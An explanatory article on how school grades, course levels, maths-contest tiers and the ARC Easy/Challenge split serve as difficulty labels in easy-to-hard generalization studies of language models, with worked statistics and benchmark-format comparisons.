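# School grades and competition tiers as difficulty labels in language model research

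## What an easy-to-hard study needs from a difficulty label

A difficulty label gives a question's intended difficulty, such as "grade 5", "college" or "level 3". Schools and contest organisers create these labels for their own purposes, and language model researchers have borrowed them to sort questions into easy and hard. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) showed a model ten science questions, with correct answers, from American third-grade tests for children of about eight. They then tested the model on college questions in physics, mathematics, biology, chemistry and computer science. They repeated the test with ten college examples and with no examples. Compared with no examples, the third-grade questions improved the model's results a little over half as much as the college questions did.

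### Why train on easy questions

Someone who has college physics questions with answers would normally train on them. The experiment makes sense as a simulation of cases where nobody has the answers, or where the answers are expensive and often wrong.

Almost any adult can mark a third-grade science test, but even specialists get many graduate-level science questions wrong. GPQA is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that specialists wrote so that a web search would not reveal the answers. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that people who held or were working toward a doctorate in the relevant field scored 65%. Skilled people from outside the field scored 34%, after spending more than half an hour per question with unrestricted web access. Random guessing would score 25%. Answers from such people are expensive, and a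 model trained on them is trained partly on mistakes.

The wider problem is scalable oversight, which means supervising a model on tasks whose answers people cannot reliably judge. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compares two uses of the term. In the older one, from Amodei and colleagues (2016), experts are scarce, so a limited amount of human oversight must cover a lot of work. In the other, from *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), the system may be better than its supervisors at most of the skills involved, so there may be no experts to rely on.

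One possible solution is to supervise models only on tasks where supervision works. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) ask whether people can supervise a model only on easier tasks and still get one that excels at harder tasks. To answer this, they need to measure easy-to-hard generalization, which is how well a model does on hard questions after training only on easy ones. "Training" here includes fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model on a chosen set of examples. Hase and colleagues also use the word for placing examples in the prompt, which leaves the model unchanged.

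In weak-to-strong generalization, a related line of work, a weak model labels the training questions, including hard ones, and gets some of them wrong. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) treats the easy-to-hard case separately. In that case, every training answer is correct, but the training set contains no hard questions.

The motive for easy-to-hard studies is still current. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider AI agents that do safety research where human judgement of the output is systematically flawed. One option they discuss is to train the agent on a related task that people can check, for example predicting the outcomes of existing honesty tests, and hope that the skill carries over to designing a new experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. They point out that researchers who can't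 evaluate performance on the real task also can't directly measure whether the skill carried over.

### What the label has to do

An experiment on easy-to-hard generalization therefore needs substitute questions that are hard in the relevant sense but whose answers somebody already knows. The difficulty label is used to select these questions, so the experiment depends heavily on how well the label identifies them.

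In an easy-to-hard study, "hard" means hard for people. Hase and colleagues define the distinction by people's ability to answer the questions correctly, and Burns and colleagues explain that this matters because humans will ultimately provide the supervision. But questions can be hard for people in several ways. Hase and colleagues mention questions that only trained specialists can solve, that take longer, that leave people unsure of their answer, that equally qualified people disagree on, or that have a reliable but costly method of solution. A question can be hard in one of these ways but not another. For example, a long sum takes time but doesn't require a specialist, while a question about an obscure enzyme may require a biochemist, who can answer it in seconds.

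Chess puzzles on the website Lichess have a close to ideal difficulty label. The site treats each attempt as a game between the person and the puzzle and rates both on the same scale, so a puzzle's rating reflects who could solve it. Burns and colleagues used these ratings but noted as a flaw that each rating describes the whole sequence of moves, while their models had to find only the first. They also observed that most datasets carry no information about difficulty, so a label that already comes with a question's source is appealing.

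The experimenter has to split the questions into easy and hard piles, so a label that only gets the order roughly right is not enough. Mistakes in the split bias the result. If the label were pure noise, both piles would hold the same mixture of questions, a model would learn as much from one as from the other, and the experimenter would conclude that easy training works just as well as hard training. A partly wrong label biases the result in the same direction, but by less. One protection is to leave out questions of middling difficulty. In their chess experiments, Burns and colleagues set the ceiling for easy puzzles at various ratings between 800 and 1300 and counted only those above 2000 as hard. Hase and colleagues could leave out grades 6 and 7 when they split school science questions, but there was no level to leave out between "high school" and "college". Sun and colleagues split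 a five-level scale between levels 3 and 4, also without a gap.

The label should also cover a wide range, because researchers hope models will generalize far, from questions people can check to questions they cannot. No single dataset in the study by Hase and colleagues ran from third grade to college, so they had to join two, and the subject matter changed along with the grade. There must also be enough questions at the hard end. They had 603 college questions, compared with 1,143 from high school, and had to split the 603 between training the comparison model and testing. As a result, they generally used at most 160 training questions in the experiments that trained on more than a prompt's worth of examples.

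Finally, the hard questions need trusted answers, or nobody can score the test. This is difficult to reconcile with the first requirement, because if hard means that people cannot answer reliably, it is unclear who can supply the answer key. Bowman and colleagues use a compromise they call sandwiching, after a proposal by Ajeya Cotra. The researcher picks a task on which the model performs better than ordinary people but worse than experts, lets the ordinary people supervise, and brings in the experts only at the end to check. For multiple-choice questions, Bowman and colleagues use the existing answer key in place of the experts. Their test questions came partly from MMLU, a collection of exam questions. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), which introduced MMLU, reports a score of 34.5% for unspecialised online workers and estimates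 89.8% for experts. Four of the five people whom Bowman and colleagues recruited averaged 57% on a sample of 100 questions without help. The researchers excluded the fifth, who scored 84%, because the design needs supervisors who lack the knowledge.

The questions in these studies are hard for most people, but somebody knows the answers, as one would expect of exams and contests, whose setters have to know them. This is arguably as much a reason for researchers to use exams and contests as the labels are. But it also means that such studies cannot cover questions that no one can answer. Hase and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and give unsolved scientific questions as an example.

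Four datasets supply most of the material:

- **ARC** is a set of 7,787 multiple-choice science questions from school tests for grades 3 to 9, which Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018), in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, divided into an Easy Set and a Challenge Set.
- **MMLU** has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, some of which carry a level in their name, such as "High School Psychology" and "Professional Psychology".
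- **GSM8K** consists of about 8,500 arithmetic word problems of two to eight steps, and Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, expect a bright middle-school student to manage every one of them.
- **MATH**, from Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, contains 12,500 problems from high-school mathematics contests, each with a worked solution, a final answer that a program can check, and a level from 1 to 5.

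Unlike the other datasets, GSM8K has a single label, "grade school," for the whole set, which can't separate easy problems from hard ones. Studies that split it into easy and hard halves usually do so by the number of solution steps.

### The school ladder and the contest ladder

American children usually start first grade at six and move up a grade each year, so a pupil's age at the start of a grade is about the grade number plus five. Grades 3 to 5 are in elementary school (ages 8 to 11), grades 6 to 8 in middle school (11 to 14) and grades 9 to 12 in high school (14 to 18). Americans use "college" to mean undergraduate study, which normally starts at 18.

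The contest sequence has more levels and stricter entry requirements. The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) runs every level except the highest, the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). More than 300,000 students a year take the opening contests, the AMC 8, AMC 10 and AMC 12, according to the MAA's *American Mathematics Competitions* page. The next tiers are the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), followed by the IMO.

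| Tier | Who may enter | Format |
|---|---|---|
| AMC 8 | Students in grade 8 or below, under 15.5 years old | 25 questions in 40 minutes |
| AMC 10 | Students in grade 10 or below, under 17.5 | 25 multiple-choice questions in 75 minutes |
| AMC 12 | Students in grade 12 or below, under 19.5 | 25 multiple-choice questions in 75 minutes |
| AIME | By invitation: at least the top 2.5% on the AMC 10 and the top 5% on the AMC 12 | 15 questions in 3 hours, each answer a whole number from 0 to 999 |
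| USAMO | By invitation, on combined AMC 12 and AIME scores; students at school in the US or Canada | 6 proof problems in 9 hours over two days |
| IMO | Up to six school students per country, about 20 or younger | 6 problems in 9 hours over two days |

A junior olympiad, the USAJMO, takes the best students from the AMC 10 route, and the MAA invites about 500 students a year to the two olympiads combined. There are also minor alternative routes, such as a separate talent search that can lead to the AIME. Under the IMO's *Regulations*, each country is to choose its IMO team through a national olympiad or an equivalent.

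The numbers in AMC 8, AMC 10 and AMC 12 are maximum school grades, so a gifted ten-year-old may sit the AMC 12. The AMC 12 differs from the AMC 10 partly in syllabus, since it adds trigonometry and advanced algebra (neither includes calculus). From the AIME upward, students qualify through a high score on the tier below. The MAA describes AIME questions as much more difficult than those of the AMC 10 and 12, but the students who attempt them are also much stronger, so raw success rates are hard to compare across tiers.

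The form of the answer also changes across tiers. Up to the AIME, a program can compare a model's answer with the key. Olympiad problems require proofs, which need a marking scheme and a competent grader; at the IMO, each solution receives 0 to 7 points. The hardest tiers therefore also take the most work to score.

### Rank correlation and the simplest IRT model

To check a label against something else, people's scores for instance, one needs a number for how far two orderings of the same questions agree. Rank correlation supplies it, on a scale from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to -1 (the reverse order). The usual version, Spearman's, replaces every value by its rank and correlates the ranks. Without ties the formula is

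ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of questions and d is the difference between a question's two ranks. Suppose a label puts five questions in the order A, B, C, D, E, and people's scores put them in the order B, A, C, E, D. Four questions are one place out and C is in place, so the squared differences sum to 4, and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. For a sense of real values, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found a correlation of 0.56 between the length of a MATH answer and how hard language models find the problem.

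School grades and levels produce many ties, because hundreds of questions share a label such as "level 3". Tied questions each get the average of the ranks they occupy, so a coarse label cannot reach a rank correlation of 1 with a fine-grained score, even if it puts every question in the right group. With many questions split into k groups of equal size, the highest possible correlation is √(1 − 1/k²). This is 0.87 for an easy/hard split and 0.98 for five levels, so coarseness alone cannot explain a correlation of 0.2.

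The other tool gives each question a difficulty score of its own. The plainest score is percent correct, the share of test takers who solved an item (a single question in a test or dataset), but it depends on who took the test. Item response theory (IRT) gets around this by estimating item difficulty and solver ability together from records of who solved what. In its simplest form, the one-parameter or Rasch model, the chance that solver j solves item i is

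1 / (1 + e^−(ability_j − difficulty_i))

The chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between the solver's ability and the item's difficulty. A solver of ability 1 has a 50% chance on an item of difficulty 1, a 73% chance on one of difficulty 0, and a 12% chance on one of difficulty 3. For a weaker solver, of ability -1, the chances on the items of difficulty 0 and 3 drop to 27% and 2%. A computer fits the model by searching for the abilities and difficulties that best account for the whole table of right and wrong answers. The solvers may be people or, as in the work of Kordi and colleagues, language models.

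The model can distinguish the difficulty of contest problems that have the same percent correct. If half the AMC 8 entrants solve a certain AMC 8 problem and half the AIME entrants solve a certain AIME problem, percent correct is 50 for both. If the typical AMC 8 entrant has ability 0 and the typical AIME entrant has ability 3, the model assigns the problems difficulties of about 0 and 3 and predicts that the typical AMC 8 entrant would have a 5% chance of solving the AIME problem. The model can place the two groups on one scale only if their records overlap, for example through students who took both contests.

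The model also makes the strong assumption that items have the same order of difficulty for every solver. If different items are hard for people and for language models, a single set of difficulties will not describe both, and researchers have to fit each population separately and compare the results. A smaller flaw is that the formula lets a weak solver's chance of success fall toward zero, even though a blind guess on a four-option question from ARC or MMLU is right a quarter of the time.

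## School grades and course levels as labels

The common datasets differ in how many questions each school label covers. ARC gives every question its own grade, MMLU assigns one level to all the questions in a subject, and GSM8K uses a single description for the whole dataset.

### Who assigned the levels

Clark and colleagues built ARC from existing test questions and kept the grade, from 3 to 9, that each examiner was writing for. The questions came from tests in 16 American states, a national assessment and an international one, but a partner that the researchers do not name supplied 5,128 of the 7,787 questions (66%). They do not explain how this partner chose its grades. American states set their own science standards, so one state may test in grade 4 what another tests in grade 5, and ARC's "grade 5" label therefore combines several curricula.

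Undergraduate and graduate students collected MMLU's questions by hand from free online sources, such as practice questions for medical licensing and graduate admission exams. Hendrycks and colleagues sorted them into 57 subjects, 25 of which have a level in their name: one elementary, 14 high school, six college and four professional. The other 32 have no level in their name, even when it is obvious, as with abstract algebra, a university subject. Only biology, chemistry, computer science, mathematics and physics appear at both high school and college level, and Hase and colleagues used these five subjects.

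The "high school" label in MMLU can also cover quite advanced material. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the High School Psychology questions to those in Advanced Placement exams. Advanced Placement courses teach introductory university material to high-school students, and many American colleges give credit for a good exam result. If other high school subjects in MMLU draw on similar exams, some "high school" questions cover first-year college material.

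Cobbe and colleagues had people write new problems for GSM8K, so the dataset has no examiners and no target class. The "grade school" in its name is an everyday American term for elementary school, but Cobbe and colleagues use it loosely for mathematics that never goes beyond early algebra and rarely requires the solver to define a variable. They wanted problems that would challenge the large language models of 2021 without being out of reach.

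### What a grade records

A grade records when pupils in a particular school system are supposed to learn something, which can depend on details that have little to do with difficulty. In *MathFish*, Lucy, August and colleagues (2024) asked teachers whether problems written by language models fitted the curriculum standards the models were meant to follow. One first-grade standard covers word problems that add three whole numbers whose total is at most 20. A teacher rejected a problem about beads because 11 + 12 is more than 20. A total of 23 is only slightly harder than a total of 19, but it belongs to a later part of the curriculum.

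Grade and difficulty are still related, especially in mathematics, where later topics build on earlier ones. For example, a pupil who cannot multiply will struggle to solve linear equations. Many school science topics don't depend on each other, and their order is partly conventional.

Two ARC questions that Kordi and colleagues reproduce show how far a question's grade can diverge from its difficulty. In one, a third-grade question, a force pushes a ball rolling along the ground in the direction it is already moving. The pupil must choose whether the ball stops, slows down, speeds up or carries on as before. The intended answer is that it speeds up, but a pupil who thinks about friction may hesitate, because a rolling ball slows down by itself and a gentle push might only keep its speed constant.

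An eighth-grade question asks for a possible drawback of building a dam on a river, and the answer is that the dam stops sediment from flowing downstream. Two of the three wrong options are benefits (more water for farms and less seasonal flooding), so a careful reader can rule them out without knowing anything about dams. A third-grader may not know what sediment is, so it makes sense to ask the question in a later grade. But for someone who has had both lessons, the dam question is probably easier than the third-grade one. Kordi and colleagues chose these questions because the third-grade one was hard for language models and the eighth-grade one was easy, so the pair shows that such reversals exist but not how common they are.

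The distinction matters for language models because their training text includes material from every grade. A pupil may fail a question because they haven't been taught the topic yet, but a model rarely fails for that reason. Presumably, a school question's difficulty for a model depends mostly on how hard it is compared with other questions on the same topic, and the grade is a poor indicator of that.

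Course levels have the same weakness. Kordi and colleagues also give examples from MMLU-Pro, a revised version of MMLU. A high school question asks how many people a polling organisation must survey to get a 95% confidence interval with a margin of error of at most 2.5 percentage points. The usual formula gives

n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.025² = 1,536.64

and the answer is 1,537. The student has to know the formula, assume an evenly divided electorate (the worst case) and round up, and 1,536 is also among the ten options. A college question describes an enzyme that moves a nitrogen group from one reactant to another and asks what kind of enzyme it is. The answer is "transferase", which a student could almost guess from the name.

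Questions with the same level can also differ a lot in difficulty. Hendrycks and colleagues' example of high school mathematics includes a question about how many numbers there are from 25 to 100, which takes one subtraction and some care with the endpoints. It also asks for the sum i + i² + i³ + … + i²⁵⁹, where i is the square root of −1. The student must know about complex numbers and notice that the powers of i repeat in a cycle of four (i, −1, −i, 1) that adds up to zero. The first 256 terms cancel, which leaves i − 1 − i = −1.

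Clark and colleagues report "substantial overlap in difficulty among grade levels" in ARC and say that every grade contains both easy and difficult questions. Their evidence is that the mix of grades is similar in the Easy and Challenge sets. Two simple algorithms sorted the questions into these sets, so this is evidence about what was difficult for programs of the time, not for children. Overlap is likely for children too, because examiners usually put easier and harder questions in the same test. If every fifth-grader got the same score, the test would be of little use for comparing them.

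Hase and colleagues take a question's grade as the level of education that would typically enable someone to answer it, which is a stronger interpretation than the label's origin justifies. The examiners recorded only the class they wrote the question for, and many pupils in that class may get it wrong. For some ARC questions, the original source also gave a difficulty score from 1 to 3 and a rating of the kind of thinking required, from remembering a fact to evaluating an argument. The difficulty score would be redundant if grade already measured difficulty. Hase and colleagues found fairly low correlations between the difficulty measures they compared, and concluded that the measures capture different aspects of difficulty.

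### Matching problems to a curriculum

Researchers can get a more precise label than "grade school" by matching each problem to a curriculum. The usual choice in the US is the Common Core, a set of standards for mathematics that 41 states use, according to *From Next-Token to Mathematics* (2024). Each standard has a code and a short description of a skill or concept. In the code 4.NBT.A.1, for example, 4 is the grade, NBT is the domain (number and operations in base ten), A is a group of related standards, and 1 is the standard within that group. Lucy and colleagues compiled 385 standards from kindergarten to grade 12, along with about 9,900 problems that two publishers of teaching materials had already matched to standards.

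They then had GPT-4 match each problem in GSM8K's test set to standards by picking one or more domains, then groups within those domains, and finally individual standards. GSM8K covered 32.2% of all the standards and 56.1% of those for kindergarten to grade 5. The three most common standards concern word problems with basic arithmetic and belong to grades 2, 3 and 4. But two of the most frequent domains were expressions and equations (25.8%) and ratios and proportional relationships (21.8%), which the Common Core teaches in grades 6 to 8. Some problems matched eighth-grade standards on linear equations. Although GSM8K has one label for all its problems, they seem to span at least grades 2 to 8.

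These figures are rough because GPT-4 was not good at the task. On problems with known standards, it chose exactly the right set 4.8% of the time, and its choices overlapped with the right ones about half the time. Of the standards it chose, 80.5% came from the right domain but only 44.9% from the right grade. The grade it gives a single GSM8K problem is therefore unreliable. Lucy and colleagues found that language models solved fewer of the problems with higher estimated grades, which suggests that the estimates contain some information. GPT-4 may also have tended to assign higher grades to problems that looked complicated.

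Teachers would do better, but in the study by Lucy and colleagues, a teacher needed 5 to 15 minutes to check one problem against one standard. At that rate, checking each of GSM8K's 8,500 problems against one standard would take about 700 to 2,100 hours.

*From Next-Token to Mathematics* avoids the matching step by using a program to generate problems for a given standard, so the grade is known in advance. The method covers 44 of the 229 standards for kindergarten to grade 8, because the program had to be able to generate problems with a written final answer. Problems labeled "grade 5" in such a dataset therefore cover only the part of grade 5 that is easy to automate.

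### School levels outside the United States

The Common Core is an American curriculum, and Lucy and colleagues warn that it may not apply in other countries. The names of school stages also mean different things in different countries. Chinese middle school usually covers grades 7 to 9, so a ninth-grader is in middle school in China and in high school in the US.

Several Chinese benchmarks use school stages as difficulty levels. Huang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *C-EVAL*, collected 13,948 multiple-choice questions in 52 subjects, mostly from mock exams, and divided the subjects into four "difficulty levels":

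| Level | Subjects | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Middle school | 7 | 1,409 |
| High school | 8 | 1,594 |
| College | 25 | 6,249 |
| Professional | 12 | 4,696 |

As in MMLU, each subject is assigned a single level. Huang and colleagues used the standard school subjects for the two lower levels, and chose college subjects from the education ministry's list of undergraduate majors and professional subjects from a national directory of vocational qualifications. The professional level includes the exams for both tour guides and physicians, so tour guide questions are labeled as harder than questions on advanced mathematics, a college subject.

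Huang and colleagues evidently did not consider a subject's educational level a good guide to its difficulty. When they selected eight especially challenging subjects for a separate benchmark, C-EVAL HARD, they looked for subjects that require difficult reasoning. They took five from college, three from high school (mathematics, physics and chemistry) and none from the professional level.

The subjects also change from one level to the next. All seven middle school subjects reappear at high school level, so one can compare middle school physics with high school physics. Few subjects repeat across the levels above that, and comparing "high school" with "professional" largely means comparing school subjects with subjects like tax accounting or fire safety.

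*M3KE* (2023) has 20,477 questions and a similar range of levels, starting from primary school. The researchers used entrance exam questions where possible, and for the college level they chose subjects from the national entrance exam for master's degrees. Its college level is closer to what a student should know at the end of a degree, whereas a college question in MMLU may come from any undergraduate course. *E-EVAL* (2024) has 4,351 questions, all from primary, middle and high school, and presents these stages as levels of difficulty.

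*M3Exam* (2023) extends the approach to several countries, sorting 12,317 questions from official exams in nine languages into three educational levels. This makes the exams comparable by stage of schooling, but two questions at the same level may not be equally hard, because countries teach different things at each stage and their exams serve different purposes. Checking this would require data on how pupils did on the questions, which exam benchmarks seldom include. *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (2026) does provide nationwide figures for questions from Japan's middle-school assessment.

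### How coarse the labels are

The five MMLU subjects that Hase and colleagues used have only two levels, with nearly twice as many high school questions as college ones. Two questions picked at random have a 55% chance of being at the same level, in which case the label doesn't indicate which is harder.

ARC has seven grades, but the questions are very unevenly distributed:

| Grade | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
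|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 270 | 824 | 1,607 | 263 | 929 | 3,211 | 683 |

Grades 5 and 8 together account for 62% of the ARC dataset, probably because many American states test science in only a few grades. Two randomly chosen questions have different grade labels 75% of the time.

For groups of unequal size, the cap that ties place on rank correlation is

√(1 − sum of p³)

where p is each group's share of the questions. This works out at 0.82 for the five MMLU subjects and 0.96 for ARC. Coarseness is thus a real handicap for the two-level label but a minor one for ARC's grades, whose main problem is the spread of difficulty within each grade.

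Researchers often make the labels even coarser by merging grades. Hase and colleagues combined grades 3 to 5 into one easy group and compared it with grade 8. In ARC as a whole, 59% of the grade 3 to 5 questions are from grade 5, so such a split mostly compares questions for ten-year-olds with questions for thirteen-year-olds.

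## The ARC Easy and Challenge sets

Besides its grade, every ARC question has a label of "Easy" or "Challenge". Clark and colleagues ran two simple programs on all 7,787 questions. The 2,590 questions that both programs got wrong became the Challenge Set, and the other 5,197 became the Easy Set. The split used neither human judgments of difficulty nor pupils' scores, but the names can lead people to treat the sets as difficulty labels. For example, *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026) describes ARC as "split into two difficulties".

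The Easy or Challenge label is also easier to obtain than the grade. The Allen Institute for AI (AI2) offers the two sets as separate parts of a download on Hugging Face. Each question comes with an identifier, its answer options and the correct answer, but no grade.

### The two programs

Both programs used the same 280 GB collection of web text, which contains about 50 billion words.

The retrieval solver checks whether some web page already states the answer. For each option, it sends the question and the option to a search engine as one query and records the engine's score for the best-matching sentence. That sentence must share at least one word with the question and one with the option, not counting words like "the". The solver picks the option with the highest score.

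The word co-occurrence solver looks at which words tend to appear near each other. It uses a measure called pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(x, y) = log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

Here x and y are words or short phrases, p(x) and p(y) are their probabilities of appearing in the text, and p(x, y) is the probability that they appear together within a window of ten words. For unrelated words, p(x, y) equals p(x) p(y), so the PMI is log 1 = 0. The more often two words appear together relative to chance, the higher their PMI.

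Suppose "barometer" appears in 1 of every 100,000 windows, and "pressure" and "speed" each appear in 1 of every 1,000. By chance, "barometer" would appear with "pressure" in 1 of every 100 million windows, and with "speed" equally often. If it actually appears with "pressure" in 200 of every 100 million windows and with "speed" in 2, the PMIs are log 200 ≈ 5.3 and log 2 ≈ 0.7. For each option, the program averages the PMIs of every word or phrase in the question paired with every word or phrase in the option. It picks the option with the highest average.

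One ARC question asks which property of air a barometer measures: speed, pressure, humidity or temperature. The retrieval solver finds sentences such as "A barometer measures the pressure of air molecules". The co-occurrence solver finds that "pressure" often appears near both "barometer" and "air". Both solvers choose correctly, so the question is in the Easy Set, although one correct solver would have been enough.

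Another question asks which property of a mineral a person can determine just by looking: luster, mass, weight or hardness. The answer is luster, the way a surface reflects light. The web collection has no sentence similar to "a material's luster can be determined by looking at it", and "mineral" appears unusually often near wrong options such as "hardness". Both programs answer incorrectly, so the question is in the Challenge Set.

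People may well find the luster question easier than the barometer question, which requires them to remember a fact. Anyone who knows the word "luster" can work out the answer, because mass, weight and hardness aren't visible. Another Challenge question asks where a sidewalk will feel hottest on a warm, clear day, and the answer is "in direct sunlight".

Luck also affects the split. If both solvers guessed independently on a four-option question, at least one would be right 44% of the time (1 − 0.75²), and the question would count as Easy. On Clark and colleagues' Easy test set, the retrieval solver scored 74% and the co-occurrence solver 78%. Since at least one solver got each Easy question right, both must have been right on about 52% of them, ignoring ties. The other 48% would be Challenge questions if the one solver that got them right had missed them.

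### School grades in the two sets

The published counts show how similar the mix of grades is in the two sets:

| Grade | Challenge questions | Easy questions | Share of the grade in Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94 (3.6%) | 176 (3.4%) | 35% |
| 4 | 233 (9.0%) | 591 (11.4%) | 28% |
| 5 | 506 (19.5%) | 1,101 (21.2%) | 31% |
| 6 | 84 (3.2%) | 179 (3.4%) | 32% |
| 7 | 372 (14.4%) | 557 (10.7%) | 40% |
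| 8 | 1,072 (41.4%) | 2,139 (41.2%) | 33% |
| 9 | 229 (8.8%) | 454 (8.7%) | 34% |

The average school grade of the questions is about 6.75 in the Challenge Set and 6.65 in the Easy Set. The rank correlation between a question's grade and its set is about 0.02. Third-grade questions are slightly more likely to be in the Challenge Set than ninth-grade questions.

The two labels agree too little for both to be good measures of how hard the questions are for people.

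### What the split achieved

Clark and colleagues created the split because simple text matching can answer many of the school test questions used to measure progress in AI. A system's overall score therefore mostly reflects how well it matches text, which gives researchers an incentive to keep refining simple methods. Clark and colleagues wanted a set of questions on which those methods fail, and they acknowledged that their filter only approximates the informal idea of a hard question.

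Clark and colleagues tested seven other systems, including a version of the retrieval solver that used a different text collection. None did significantly better than random guessing on the Challenge Set, but six of the seven scored between 50% and 63% on the Easy Set.

Part of this gap exists because most of the systems started with a similar text search, so they tended to fail on the same questions as the retrieval solver. TableILP, which reasons over tables of science facts, was the exception. It scored 36% on Easy and 27% on Challenge, a gap of 9 points, compared with 24 to 42 points for the others. Its tables covered few of the questions, which also kept its Easy score low.

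Systems based on language models soon did better. *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (2019), which describes AI2's question-answering system Aristo, reports that the parts of Aristo based on language models did best even on the Challenge questions.

### What Challenge questions require

In *A Systematic Classification of Knowledge, Reasoning, and Context within the ARC Dataset*, Boratko, Padigela and colleagues (2018) studied what knowledge and reasoning people need to answer Challenge questions. At least three of their ten annotators labeled each of 192 questions, choosing from seven types of knowledge and nine types of reasoning. The most common type of knowledge was basic facts, which a majority of annotators chose for 69 questions. Causes and processes came next, with 33.

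The annotators were unanimous about the main type of knowledge for 64 questions, but about the main type of reasoning for only 27. A majority of them chose multi-step reasoning, which combines at least two facts, for just 6 questions. This only weakly supports the idea that Challenge questions require advanced reasoning.

The disagreement may arise partly because the reasoning a question requires depends on what information is available to the solver. Boratko and colleagues give the example of a question about how giant redwoods change energy from one form to another. If a text says that trees change solar energy into chemical energy, the solver only has to match the text to an answer option. If the text says this about plants, the solver also needs to know that trees are plants.

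Boratko and colleagues also had the annotators rewrite search queries and mark relevant sentences. They gave 47 questions to a program that finds answers in text. It answered 7 correctly with the sentences from the standard search and 27 with the sentences the annotators chose. For many of these questions, the main obstacle was finding the right text, so a question's place in the Challenge Set partly reflects how badly its wording works as a search query.

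### How the answer format changes the scores

Researchers usually score language models on multiple-choice questions in one of two ways. In the first, they give the model the question with one option at a time and compare the probabilities it assigns to each option's words, usually adjusting for length. In the second, they give it the question with all the options in a lettered list and take the letter with the highest probability as its answer.

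Borchmann (2024), in *In Case You Missed It*, found that showing a model all the answer options together, rather than one at a time, greatly affects ARC scores. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, scored 64% on the Challenge Set with one option at a time and 93% with all options visible. Showing all the options also made the gap between Easy and Challenge up to six times smaller across the models he compared.

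Borchmann explains that some questions require comparing the options. One example asks which of several things most likely has the greatest mass, and "puppy" is an option. It is correct if the other options are a chicken and a lizard, but wrong if they include a horse. A model given only "puppy" can't determine whether it is correct. Borchmann had GPT-4o sort the ARC questions and estimated that 31% of Challenge questions and 21% of Easy questions are hard to answer without the other options.

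Boratko and colleagues' annotators had a similar category, "question logic", for questions that make no sense without their options. When the researchers combined the annotators' rankings, this was the main type of reasoning for about a third of the questions, more than any other type. That fits Borchmann's estimate, although the annotators often disagreed about individual questions.

The original filter probably made such questions more common in the Challenge Set. Both of its programs scored each option separately, so they could not compare options, just as a language model cannot when it sees one option at a time.

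The choice of format also exaggerated the progress of language models. Meta reported Challenge scores of 57.4% for Llama 2 70B and 92.9% for Llama 3 70B. When Borchmann tested both models, Llama 2 scored 57.4% and Llama 3 scored 64.2% with one option at a time, compared with 79.6% and 91.3% with all options visible. Most of the reported 35-point improvement therefore came from a change of format. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for such tests, had already collected published Challenge scores for Llama 2 13B that ranged from 48.8% to 67.6%, with the highest from the format that shows all options.

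More recent models show the same pattern. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, tested 22 open models without worked examples:

| Models | Format | Easy | Challenge | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 22 | One option at a time | 62.6% | 41.5% | 21.1 |
| Average of 22 | All options visible | 89.1% | 77.8% | 11.3 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | One option at a time | 62.2% | 42.1% | 20.1 |
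| Qwen3-14B-Base | All options visible | 98.0% | 93.6% | 4.4 |

Qwen3-14B-Base is far from the strongest model of 2026, so the Challenge Set is probably no longer very difficult for the leading models.

Challenge is still harder than Easy, even though the gap in percentage points is smaller. The gap has to be small when a model gets almost everything right. With all options visible, Qwen3-14B-Base got 6.4% of Challenge questions and 2.0% of Easy questions wrong, so its error rate was about three times as high on Challenge. When it saw one option at a time, its error rate was only about 1.5 times as high.

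The Rasch model's difficulty scale is better suited to this comparison. By a rough calculation from the 22-model averages, Challenge questions are about 0.85 higher on this scale than Easy ones in both formats, enough to lower a 50% chance of success to 30%. After a correction for lucky guesses, the difference is about 1.3 with one option at a time and 0.9 with all options visible. Borchmann attributes the Challenge Set's apparent difficulty mainly to the format. The format does seem to be the main reason for the low scores, but Challenge questions remain somewhat harder for language models in either format.

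*Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) reports that both formats are still common. One reason, according to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), is that small models without further training often can't handle lettered options. For example, when Lee and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B ten worked examples, it scored 70% on the Easy Set when shown one option at a time, but only 38% with lettered options.

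A low Challenge score can therefore be misleading even in a recent report. *Think Twice* (2026) reports scores between 38% and 60% for a group of models that includes Qwen3-8B. Lee and colleagues measured 92% for the base version of that model with all options visible and 41% with one option at a time, so *Think Twice* presumably used the second format. Other details of a test can matter as much. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports 40% on 500 Challenge questions for the chat version of Qwen3-8B, while Lee and colleagues measured 91% for the same version. The gap most likely comes from a difference in how the two tests prompted the model or read its answers.

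### Use in easy-to-hard studies

Few easy-to-hard studies seem to train on the Easy Set and test on the Challenge Set, even though the split already exists and is large, with 2,251 Easy training questions and 1,172 Challenge test questions. Hase and colleagues merged the two sets and used grades and other measures of difficulty instead.

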